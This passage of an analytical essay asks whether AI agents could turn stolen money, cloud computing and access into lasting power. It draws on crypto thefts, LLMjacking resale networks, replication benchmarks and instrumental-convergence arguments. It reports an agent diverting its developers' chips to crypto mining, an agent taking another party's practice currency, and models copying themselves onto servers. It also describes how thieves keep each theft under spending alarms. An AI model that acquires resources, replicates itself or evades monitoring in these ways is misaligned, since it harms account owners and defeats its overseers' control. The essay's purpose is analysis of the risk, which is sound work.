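| Next purchase | After a complaint (48 accounts) | Without a complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through another bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Overall, complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. This was still expensive, because the old bank might keep money it had held back against refunds, in many cases more than $1 million. Complaints did more damage to sellers of pirated software. Six of the 16 accounts that had drawn complaints were lost and left the seller unable to take payment again, compared with eight of the 44 accounts without complaints. These numbers are small, but sellers' messages are consistent with them. One seller wrote on a Russian-language forum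 in late 2011 that all the sales programmes for such software had closed.

McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because it covered every known seller and pursued each new account. Two sellers still kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse. Pharmacies adapted more successfully. Some disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries, and others asked new customers for identity documents to keep out undercover buyers. The identity checks also drove away genuine customers, and one advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. A few sellers tried Bitcoin, apparently without success.

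### What cryptocurrency changed

A thief who steals cryptocurrency directly doesn't need a mule to make the transfer irreversible, because no bank can cancel it once the network has recorded it. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. American authorities blame the North Korea-linked Lazarus group. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that by 4 March the thieves had converted 83% of the roughly 500,000 stolen ether (Ethereum's currency) into bitcoin and spread it across 6,954 wallets. Investigators and exchanges had frozen 3% (ForkLog, 2025).

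According to Zhou's later figures in ForkLog, the frozen share had risen to only 3.8% by 21 April. Investigators had lost track of 27.6%, up from 20% in early March. They could still follow the other 68.6%, about $960 million, because the blockchain records every transfer publicly. But only someone who controls a wallet can move its contents, so investigators usually have to wait until the money reaches a company that will freeze it.

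Bybit (2026) reported in August that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that more than 28 exchanges and other companies holding cryptocurrency for customers had frozen another $30.5 million. Nearly 18 months after the theft, these sums together made up about 5% of what was stolen. In Florêncio and Herley's five cases, banks had blocked or reversed transfers of about 80% of the money. Those cases are too few and too selective for a close comparison, but they suggest how much protection a victim loses when nobody can reverse the payment.

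The thieves may not be able to spend the other 95%. To use it outside cryptocurrency, they have to find someone who will exchange it for ordinary money, and exchanges that check their customers' identities may refuse. Much of the money that investigators lost track of went first through mixers, services that combine many people's coins to hide who owns which, and then to brokers and sites where people trade directly with one another. One mixer, Wasabi, handled about $90 million. People who accept stolen coins take a risk and presumably charge for it. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* predicts that far less than $1.5 billion will reach North Korea's government.

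An American court has also issued a preliminary injunction against moving some of the stolen assets. An exchange will probably comply, but an anonymous wallet holder can ignore it.

Cryptocurrency has therefore removed much of the risk that a transfer will be reversed, but the thief still has to convert the money. The Bybit case may be a poor guide to how hard this is for others, because its thieves were experienced and apparently had a state behind them. A beginner would probably do worse with the same sum, but a beginner with $50,000 would attract much less attention, unless people were already watching the wallets, as they were with WannaCry.

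### What a language model could do

Gangs recruit mules mostly by exchanging messages with them. Krebs on Security (2019) describes a Russian-speaking gang that communicated with its mules in writing around 2011. Krebs used the messages to identify companies the gang was robbing, and phoned those companies so they could ask their banks to stop pending transfers. A language model could probably write to far more recruits than a person could, answer their questions and keep them working to a deadline. Gressel's and Hackenburg's experiments on trust and fundraising support this indirectly, though neither tested recruitment for a crime.

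If a model increased the number of mules in the earlier example from 20 to 100, the thief would receive $810,000 instead of $162,000. But Florêncio and Herley suspect that only a small and mostly poor part of the population would agree to work as mules. If many thieves used the same model, they would compete for these recruits while banks learned to recognize the pattern. Florêncio and Herley wrote that "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs" in a similar argument about easy criminal work in general.

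Other steps require a person who can show up and present identification. When Florêncio and Herley wrote, opening an American account required a government identity document, a social security number and a visit to a branch. SecurityWeek describes accomplices who flew to the United States on temporary visas and opened accounts with fake passports. Banks that open accounts online no longer require the visit but still check the customer's identity. A model can fill in the application, but a thief has to supply documents that pass the check or recruit someone who already has an account. A mule who sends cash through Western Union also has to show identification and sign.

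Moving cryptocurrency between wallets requires neither. A program can create thousands of wallets and divide money among them, and an agent that can use a terminal could run such a program. The simulated thefts from smart contracts end just before this stage. Converting the coins into ordinary money is harder to automate because the agent would have to deal with a broker, who might demand identification or keep the coins.

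A money mule can disappear with the cash, and a seller of stolen passwords can sell the same list to ten people. Criminals cheated in these ways cannot sue. Established groups can rely on people they already know or threaten those who cheat them. A newcomer, whether a person or an AI agent, has no such connections and would probably lose money finding out whom to trust. An agent could avoid some of this risk by spending cryptocurrency directly with a supplier that accepts it, since it would then not need to cash out.

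## Stolen and rented computing power

A thief who wants computing power can often steal it directly, without turning anything into cash first. Many companies rent computers from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which start machines on request and charge for their use. The request is text, and so is the credential that identifies the customer. Anyone who has the credential can send the same request, and the provider bills the real customer.

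A thief's access to computing power depends on the stolen credential. An API key for a language model lets a program send the model questions and receive answers. That may be all a criminal wants, but the model stays on the provider's computers, and the thief cannot use their chips for anything else. A cloud credential with wider permissions lets its holder start new machines and run any software on them.

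### Reselling access to AI models

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over the theft of access to its AI services. Two months later it named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, whom it places at the centre of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected credentials that customers had left exposed in public sources. They used these to enter the accounts, got around the services' safeguards and resold access. Buyers also received detailed instructions for producing forbidden material, including sexual images of celebrities. These are claims in a civil case, and Microsoft has an interest in showing that customers' exposed credentials were the weak point.

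The network divided its work roughly as the Conti gang had. "Creators" wrote the tools, "providers" adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and "users" made the images. Users therefore needed hardly any skill. According to an unverified tip to Microsoft's lawyers, one of the network's relay services had more than 3,500 users. teiss, a security news site, reports that Microsoft discovered the breach in July 2024 and that the group seems to have targeted other AI companies too. After a court order let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, some members began blaming one another.

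This trade had become more organised by November 2026, when Google published its own investigation. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that some groups now specialise in breaking into companies' cloud accounts, while others run "LLM mixers", services that pool stolen access and sell it by subscription. One mixer, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google believes Jet Night could profit only by using stolen keys.

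A Google adviser told journalists in Warsaw that the company had seen only a few such incidents at the start of the year. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* also cites Google's finding that the average price of AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled during 2026. The increase suggests demand is growing faster than supply, although it may also reflect a shift towards company accounts, for which criminals pay more.

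### What a stolen account costs its owner

Sysdig, a cloud security company, named this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in May 2024. It first calculated that a thief could cost an account's owner more than $46,000 a day. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for a thief using Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most expensive models. These figures are possible costs of heavy use, not average losses. Sysdig sells protection against such thefts, so it benefits if they look expensive.

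Later cases support the estimate, at least for the worst thefts. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that, according to Google, charges have exceeded $100,000 in a single day and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. A thief who supplied Jet Night with keys sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million, or about $2 per request.

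The thief earns far less than the victim loses. That theft used up nearly $1 million of service in a working day, and a reseller charging $60 a month would need more than 16,000 subscribers to take in $1 million a month. The low price makes sense only because the reseller pays nothing for the service. A thief who instead used the model for their own project would get the full value of the stolen access.

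Sysdig could read many of the requests sent to language models through stolen accounts in 2024, and about 95% of those involved role-playing, much of it sexual. In one request, a student in Russia, where Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services, asked for help with a university project on chatbots. More recently, Sysdig found someone using a model on an unprotected server to power an automated attack tool. The tool was still in testing, and a Sysdig strategist quoted in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* said the company had not seen anyone use it against a third party.

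### Mining and renting

An older way to profit from stolen machines is to mine cryptocurrency on them. Mining software does calculations that help run a cryptocurrency's network and earns that currency in return. A miner needs no customers and can start at once. Sysdig's annual review (2024) describes an attack that started more than 500 mining machines in 20 seconds. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an AI agent that Alibaba was training, diverted some of its developers' chips to mining without being prompted to, and that a firewall gave the first warning of its unauthorised activity.

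Google expects criminals to turn from cryptocurrency mining to reselling access to AI models. Mining usually drains an account gradually, while heavy use of a model can run up a huge bill within hours. But mining spares the thief from running a subscription service or answering customers when a key stops working.

Someone with money can rent computing power instead of stealing it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the rental price of two Nvidia H100 chips as $5 to $8 an hour, and of one older A100 as $1 to $2. A single A100 can run a fairly capable, freely downloadable model for $24 to $48 a day. GPT-5's search of smart contracts, described earlier, made a simulated profit of only $218, which would rent an A100 for five to nine days.

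Renting computing power normally requires an account and a means of payment, and the provider may also check the customer's identity. Someone who steals an account avoids these steps, because the real customer has already passed any checks and the provider already trusts the payment method.

### How much of this an agent can do

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that splits autonomous replication into smaller tasks. To replicate, an agent would have to obtain money, computing power and a copy of its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), then install the weights on a new machine and keep them running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, according to a summary by Air and colleagues. This standard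 is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent.

The models in the original tests could rent machines from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass identity checks. A model can fill in the form, but a human accomplice may have to supply the documents, a matching face or a phone number in the customer's name, as with opening a bank account.

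The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access.

The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless considers models unlikely to replicate in real conditions, because the tests are simplified and an agent would have to complete the steps in sequence undetected. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, for example, would complete all four only 13% of the time, even if nobody tried to stop it. The institute has also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

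In 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into a server, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions. The commercial models could not copy their own weights, which their developers keep private, so they copied a freely downloadable Qwen model. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Agent | Took full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
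|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (freely downloadable) | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 |

The older Claude model could already break in every time, so the improvement was in copying, the kind of task that had been hardest for models in the institute's tests. In another run, given a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, ending in India.

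The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, stored its own login details where the agent could find them, and had chips suitable for running the model. The agent also did not have to search for a target. On the open internet it would have to find such machines, and Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck, since few servers there have suitable chips.

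For a population of copies to grow, each one has to produce more than one successor before somebody shuts it down. When a larger Qwen model had to copy itself onto the third machine in a chain, it succeeded in 6 of the 94 runs in which it did not refuse. A copy with that success rate would need about 16 attempts per successor. Air and colleagues give 30 to 60 minutes for a replication, so 16 attempts would take 8 to 16 hours. Companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder, so time may matter less than the supply of weakly defended servers with the right chips. If the copy refused as often as the model did in that test, it would need about 70 attempts instead of 16.

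### Running a model compared with training one

Training a model takes far more computing power than running a finished one. If a frontier training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 350 million chip-hours.

The assumed speed, 40% of an H100's nominal maximum, is reasonable because chips sit idle for much of a large run until data arrives or other chips finish. The nominal maximum is about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training. The size of the run is less certain, because developers rarely publish it and the largest runs keep growing.

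Air and colleagues put the price of one H100 at $2.50 to $4 an hour. A thief who could take $100,000 worth of computing power a day from an account would therefore get 25,000 chip-hours a day at the higher price and 40,000 at the lower. The table uses 25,000 and assumes that one copy of a large model needs eight chips.

| Task | Chip-hours | Time on one stolen account | Cost to rent |
|---|---|---|---|
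| Run one copy for a day | 192 | 11 minutes | $480–$768 |
| Run one copy for a year | 70,000 | 2.8 days | $175,000–$280,000 |
| Train a frontier model | 350 million | 38 years | $870 million–$1.4 billion |

A thief cannot store computing time, so the account would run about 130 copies at once for as long as the access lasted. At the lower price, the training run would still take 24 years. Even with newer chips that did ten times as much work per hour, it would take almost four years at 25,000 chip-hours a day. Newer chips also tend to cost more to rent, so the cost of the run would fall less than its duration.

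Using more accounts does not solve the problem. Finishing the training run in 100 days would take about 145,000 chips at once, or nearly 140 such accounts. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so developers normally connect them with very fast links, which machines spread across 140 companies' accounts would lack. The thief would also have to replace part of the system each time a victim cut off access. If each victim lost $1 million before doing so, the thief would need about 900 to 1,400 victims to finish the run.

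The thieves who robbed Bybit took about $1.5 billion, enough in theory to rent the 145,000 chips. But they would have had to convert the money and find a provider willing to rent that many to an unknown customer.

Stolen accounts could therefore supply enough computing power to run a model long before they could supply enough to train a frontier one. They might also be enough to train an existing model further on a particular task, which takes far less computing power than training from scratch. In either case the thief needs the model's weights. Freely downloadable models can be run without a provider's monitoring, but they are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. A stolen API key gives the thief access to a stronger model, but its developer can see the requests and stop answering them.

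The calculation also assumes that $100,000 of charges could always buy chips. Most of the losses that Google and Sysdig describe were charges for using models, and an API key for a model cannot start a machine. Even when a stolen credential can start machines, the account may have a quota, a limit on how much one customer can use. A company that has never needed a thousand advanced chips is unlikely to have permission to start that many. A quota can also cap the loss from a stolen model key, as when the operators of another resale service used up a victim's quotas serving their paying customers.

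### How long stolen access lasts

A victim who notices that a credential has been stolen can revoke it in minutes. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had found the break-ins and cancelled their keys. Revoking one key may not be enough, though, since some intruders create extra accounts. One intruder disguised such an account as an internal tool for reducing bills.

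Google's figures give some idea of how long access lasts under heavy use. At $100,000 a day, losses reach $1 million in ten days. The thief who supplied Jet Night ran up almost as much in less than eight hours. These are some of the worst cases, and there seems to be no published average.

Cloud providers can warn customers about unusual spending, but ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* points out that the warnings work only if the customer has set them up. They may also go to the finance department, where nobody may suspect a break-in. A spending cap does not depend on anyone reading a warning in time, but it can interrupt legitimate work. Logins from a country where a company has no staff are another warning sign.

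A thief can avoid some of these alarms by taking less from each account. According to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*, resellers spread their customers' requests over dozens or hundreds of accounts so that no single bill attracts attention. One service had 55 stolen keys for DeepSeek's models alone. If each company's alarm goes off at $1,000 a day above its normal spending, a thief who takes $900 worth of computing power a day from each of 100 companies gets $90,000 worth a day without setting off any alarms.

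A few chips are enough to run a model. Renting eight costs at most $768 a day at the prices above, which would stay under that alarm and might go unnoticed in a large company's bill, though the cost of a thousand would almost certainly stand out. Credentials that expire quickly protect against both small and large thefts, because they stop working even if nobody notices the theft. They offer less protection if the thief can obtain new ones.

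## Whether money, computing power and access gained this way add up to power

Someone who quietly takes a few chips from each of a hundred companies has computing power, but does not yet have power in the ordinary sense, the ability to get one's way when other people object. Stolen resources could lead to that kind of power only if their holder keeps gathering more, and does so faster than other people can take them back. Whether an AI system would keep gathering more depends on which plans it would choose.

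### Whether an AI system would choose such plans

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, thinks the danger lies in the plans themselves. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he imagines drawing a plan at random from every plan anyone could write down, with the odds weighted by length. We know only that carrying it out would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as running a fast copy of a human brain in software. Bensinger expects that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. A task that hard requires abilities that could do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to work if it gathers resources and removes threats, which endangers people because they use resources and can be threats. He extends the argument to systems trained to imitate humans, because a system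 can predict people well without thinking as they do.

Bensinger's argument starts from a plan that works. Most writing about gaining power doesn't provide one, as the laser builders and the would-be coup plotter found, but exploits and scam scripts come closer. A system that built a long plan from what it had read would therefore find some of the resource-gathering steps nearly ready to use, but would have to work out the brain science itself. This gives Bensinger some support on the means but none on the ends, since nobody has written instructions that come anywhere near the goals he has in mind.

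Critics reply that a random draw needs a rule for drawing, and that an AI system has its own way of selecting plans. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* made the related point that training favours simple solutions rather than drawing evenly from all those that score well. Suppose that 1,000 plans might reach some goal and 990 of them involve theft. A system that picks one at random will steal 99% of the time. A system that first rules out every plan involving theft will never steal, though this may lower its chance of success by an amount that depends on the world. If the best theft works 80% of the time and the best remaining plan works 60% of the time, it gives up 20 percentage points.

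Nearly executable text can increase the sacrifice involved in refusing to steal. If better instructions raise the success rate of the theft to 95% and honest work remains as slow as ever, refusing now lowers the chance of success by 35 percentage points. But the text alone doesn't determine whether a model refuses. In the university network test, Claude Code refused to attack, while the same underlying models, trained on the same text, went ahead when they ran inside ARTEMIS.

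A more abstract version of the dispute concerns instrumental convergence, the claim that most capable agents will pursue certain means, such as power, because those means are useful for most goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests this by asking what an agent with randomly generated goals would choose. He treats power as the range of options an agent has. He finds some truth in the claim, because a position that allows everything another does, and more, is at least as good whatever the agent's goals.

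Many positions do not nest in this way. One of Tarsney's examples has ten possible outcomes and two options. The first option lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome to 25% and leaves the rest at about 8% each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should take the first option, to rule that disaster out. An agent that cares about only one outcome should take the second, because the chance of that outcome is then 25%, compared with 11% under the first. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict what an unknown agent will do.

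Earned money comes close to the simple case, because its owner can still do nearly everything she could do before. A thief can buy new things but may lose bank accounts, business partners and the freedom to operate openly. So even if an agent has perfect instructions for stealing, the prediction remains uncertain until we know something about the agent's goals. Tarsney thinks the prediction is much firmer when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, and weaker in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and many others have some. None of the earlier cases gave anyone a chance of near-absolute power.

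Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that many agents will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Only the third claim supports the catastrophic conclusion, and he argues that the leading defences of that claim do not establish it.

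One of those defences is a theorem that the AI researcher Alex Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In a simplified model, keeping more options open is the best policy under most ways of assigning rewards, so most agents would avoid being switched off. Thorstad replies by replacing the model's single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents will prefer to go there. So either designers have an easy fix, or counting options is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

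Thorstad also thinks that language models understand human values too well to go badly wrong in the ways that simpler systems have. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about agents, because GPT-4o was only answering a question and had no task to finish. The OpenAI agent that took somebody else's practice currency was trying to complete a task.

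That agent is a small example of the second claim, and the public recovery phrase made its theft almost effortless. But the case provides little evidence on the third claim, which is about how much harm an agent would accept to gain power. The practice currency was worthless, and an easy theft does not show what an agent would do if the harm to others were enormous.

### Many tries and one patch

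A system that chooses to steal, or a person who uses one to steal, may succeed even with a poor method by trying it often enough. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* = 0.001 and 5,000 attempts, that chance is 99.3%.

Now suppose there is a 90% chance that a single patch or warning blocks every attempt. The thief can succeed only in the other 10% of cases, so the chance of at least one success falls to just under 10%. Even a million attempts cannot raise it above 10%. WannaCry's makers faced a similar problem when the registration of one web address stopped every copy.

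A thief can do better by using several methods that do not share a weakness. In the table, the total stays at 5,000 attempts, divided equally among the methods.

| Methods | Chance that a patch or warning blocks each one | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | 0% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 90%, independently | 33% |
| 100 | 90%, independently | 39% |

A model that can write ten different exploits is more useful to a thief than one that can run a single exploit ten times as fast. Going from ten methods to a hundred helps much less than going from one to ten. Some defences also work against many methods at once. Requiring a second proof of identity, for example, protects an account however the thief got the password.

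The formula counts successes but ignores their size, which matters here because the amounts stolen vary widely. According to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026), hackers stole cryptocurrency 207 times in the first half of 2026, a record for any six months. The median theft was about $219,000 and the mean was $4.7 million. Flaws in smart contracts accounted for 125 of the thefts but only a small share of the money. Break-ins to the systems, passwords and keys that control funds made up about 15% of the thefts and 76% of the losses.

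Collecting $1 billion would take nearly 4,600 thefts of the median size. At that record pace, all the attackers in the world would need about eleven years. Large totals come from a few very large successes. Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the three biggest hacks of 2025 accounted for 69% of what thieves took from cryptocurrency services (Payment Expert, 2025). The biggest was more than a thousand times the median. An agent that tries the same small theft thousands of times is likely to get many small sums and may never find one of the few targets that hold a large one.

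### How large the sums are

The best-known official total for cybercrime losses comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), victims reported losing $20.877 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, and fraud accounted for 85% of the losses. IC3 lists investment fraud as the costliest type, at $8.6 billion, followed by business email compromise, at $3 billion. In business email compromise, a criminal uses a company's email, or a convincing imitation of it, to redirect a payment. Both types of fraud work mainly by persuading people to send money.

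The official total leaves out victims who never complained. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans actually lost more than seven times as much, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams* (2026). The federation extrapolated from the FBI's figures, so its estimate depends heavily on how many victims it assumes did not report their losses. IC3's ransomware figures are also low, because many victims leave out lost business and the cost of repairs, according to Security Point Break (2026). Victims reported losing only $32.3 million to ransomware in 2025.

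These billions went to a great many criminals, who had their own costs to pay. The FBI's total comes from more than a million complaints, so the average loss was roughly $20,000.

The largest single thefts better show how much one group can get. In 2026 attackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, far more than the Bybit thieves had taken the year before. Most of it left the exchange's wallets within 20 minutes, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026), which cites TRM Labs. The table compares these sums with a state's foreign earnings and a developer's largest single expense.

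| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion |
| Binance theft, 2026 | $6.36 billion |
| North Korea's foreign currency revenue, 2024 | about $3.5 billion |
| Bybit theft, 2025 | $1.5 billion |
| Rented chips for one frontier training run | $0.9–1.4 billion |
| All cryptocurrency hacks, first half of 2026 | $0.97 billion |

The North Korean figure is a rough calculation. International monitors attribute at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency thefts between January 2024 and September 2025 to the country. At least $1.65 billion of that was in 2025, which leaves about $1.15 billion for 2024. Protos' *CHART* quotes their finding that such thefts brought in about a third of the country's foreign currency in 2024. Foreign currency is only part of a state's resources, since it can pay soldiers and farmers in its own money or conscript them. A leading AI developer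 likewise spends far more than the cost of one training run, because it also pays for staff, experiments and the chips that serve its customers.

In theory, the money stolen from Binance could cover the chip rental for four to seven frontier training runs. A single theft can therefore be on the scale of a small state's foreign earnings or the cost of a large developer's biggest project. To match the state's or the developer's income, the thieves would have to steal that much every year and be able to spend it.

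### Why the gains might grow

An agent can use money, computing power or access to get the others. It could rent chips with stolen money, use them to run more copies of itself, and have the copies look for security flaws they can exploit to get more money. No bank manager or voter has to approve these steps if the machines involved accept the right text. Someone building a business has to persuade lenders, employees and customers, but an intruder with a working password can act without anyone's agreement until someone notices.

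Growth of this kind needs a good return that lasts. GPT-5's search of smart contracts brought in about $1.06 for every dollar it cost. If a thief could reinvest all the takings in a larger search each time at the same return, the original $3,500 or so would double in about 12 rounds and reach $1 billion in about 207. But the last round would have to take about $1 billion from flawed contracts, slightly more than all attackers took from cryptocurrency targets of every kind in the first half of 2026. The thief would run out of flawed contracts long before then. Moving to other kinds of theft or using a better model would postpone this, but each new source has its own limit.

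Access may accumulate more dangerously than money, because one well-placed account can be worth more than anything its thief could afford to buy. Gerut (2026) reports in *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* that the Bybit attackers got in by compromising a software developer's laptop at another company. The laptop itself was worth perhaps a few thousand dollars. Access also lets an intruder do far more damage than the intruder gains in money, as in the attack on Marks & Spencer. Someone who can stop a hospital or a payment system may be able to extract concessions that money could not buy.

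However, a threat like that works only while the intruder keeps the access. The victim also learns from it that somebody has broken in, and so has good reason to look for the intruder.

### Why they might not

Large holdings attract people who want to seize them. About $3 billion of the cryptocurrency taken from Binance, nearly half, was soon frozen, iProUP reports, whereas investigators and exchanges froze only about 3% of the Bybit money in the first weeks. The difference may come from faster warnings or from the kinds of coin involved, since the companies that issue some coins can freeze them. In November 2026 the US Justice Department also obtained a court's permission to seize more than $1.2 billion of the stolen funds, according to *US moves to disrupt North Korean crypto theft* (Reddy, 2026).

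Smaller thefts usually attract much less effort. An FBI team tries to stop fraudulent transfers before the money disappears. Security Point Break reports that in 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%, but the frozen money equals only about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI. A thief is therefore fairly likely to keep a modest sum and much less likely to keep an enormous one. This limits accumulation, because a growing hoard eventually becomes worth pursuing. Splitting it among thousands of wallets makes it harder to find, but also harder to spend on anything large.

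Defenders read the same notices, manuals and research papers as attackers, and they can use the same models. They also learn from each large theft how the thieves work, so the thieves will probably find it harder to launder the proceeds of the next one in the same way. TRM Labs runs a network of more than 70 exchanges and other organisations that share the addresses of attackers' wallets. It says the network has cut response times from days to minutes, though it sells such services and so has a reason to advertise their speed.

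Lasting power also requires other people's recognition. Somebody has to sign for the land under a data centre, agree a contract for its electricity and take delivery of the chips, and a court can seize all of it if the owner paid with stolen money. A thief with $1 billion is not much closer to staging a coup than someone who has read a history of one. The thief could offer a colonel a bribe, but the colonel might keep the money and report the offer.

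Criminals sometimes secure cooperation, as the scam syndicates do from local authorities. This gives the syndicates real power over the people in their compounds. But that power is local, and it depends on officials who could withdraw their protection if a neighbouring government pressed them hard enough.

### A state that lives partly on theft

North Korea has turned stolen resources into power on a larger scale than anyone else in these cases. According to TRM Labs figures cited by iProUP, groups linked to the country stole $7.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2026, mostly from Binance, and $12.8 billion since 2017. The FBI blames the Binance theft on one of these groups. North Korea denies it, and Kim Yo Jong, its leader's sister, called the accusation absurd rhetoric. Binance has not published how the attackers got in, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the method came from anything like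 a manual.

The money seems to add to North Korea's power, as the argument for accumulation predicts. North Korea uses cryptocurrency to trade raw materials and weapons despite UN sanctions, according to the monitors' report described in The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025). Owen and També (2026), in *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity*, write that the stolen funds are assumed to support the country's weapons programme directly. This is an assumption because nobody can trace the money all the way to a missile. But sanctions leave the government few other ways to earn foreign currency, and it has little reason to spend that currency on anything it values less than weapons.

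North Korea was powerful long before there was cryptocurrency to steal, though. It already had a territory, an army and a government that its people could not remove, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, eleven years before TRM's count begins. That power protects its hackers. A foreign court can order the seizure of coins, but it cannot send police to Pyongyang, and the state can wait years before laundering what it has taken.

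Even so, the monitors found that North Korea relies on its own nationals overseas and on foreign helpers in countries including China, Russia, Cambodia and the United Arab Emirates to turn stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money (WorldECR, 2025). It also needs people abroad for its remote-work scheme, in which North Koreans with false identities get jobs as programmers at Western companies and send most of their pay home. The scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme*, and also gives the workers access to their employers' networks. The American government has sanctioned ten people behind it. One of them, a Russian intermediary, had converted nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency for North Korean officials since the start of 2025. At that rate, laundering $1 billion would take hundreds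 of such people.

An AI agent with the same stolen coins would have no territory to retreat to, no citizens to send abroad and no way to punish a broker who kept the money. But it would need less in some ways, because it has no army to feed and mostly needs chips and electricity to keep running, some of which it can buy with cryptocurrency. It could also work for somebody who already has what it lacks. A government with its own hackers could supply the protection and the brokers, and would gain a great deal from an agent that made each hacker ten times as productive. The stolen resources would then add to the power of the state, which could still switch the agent off.
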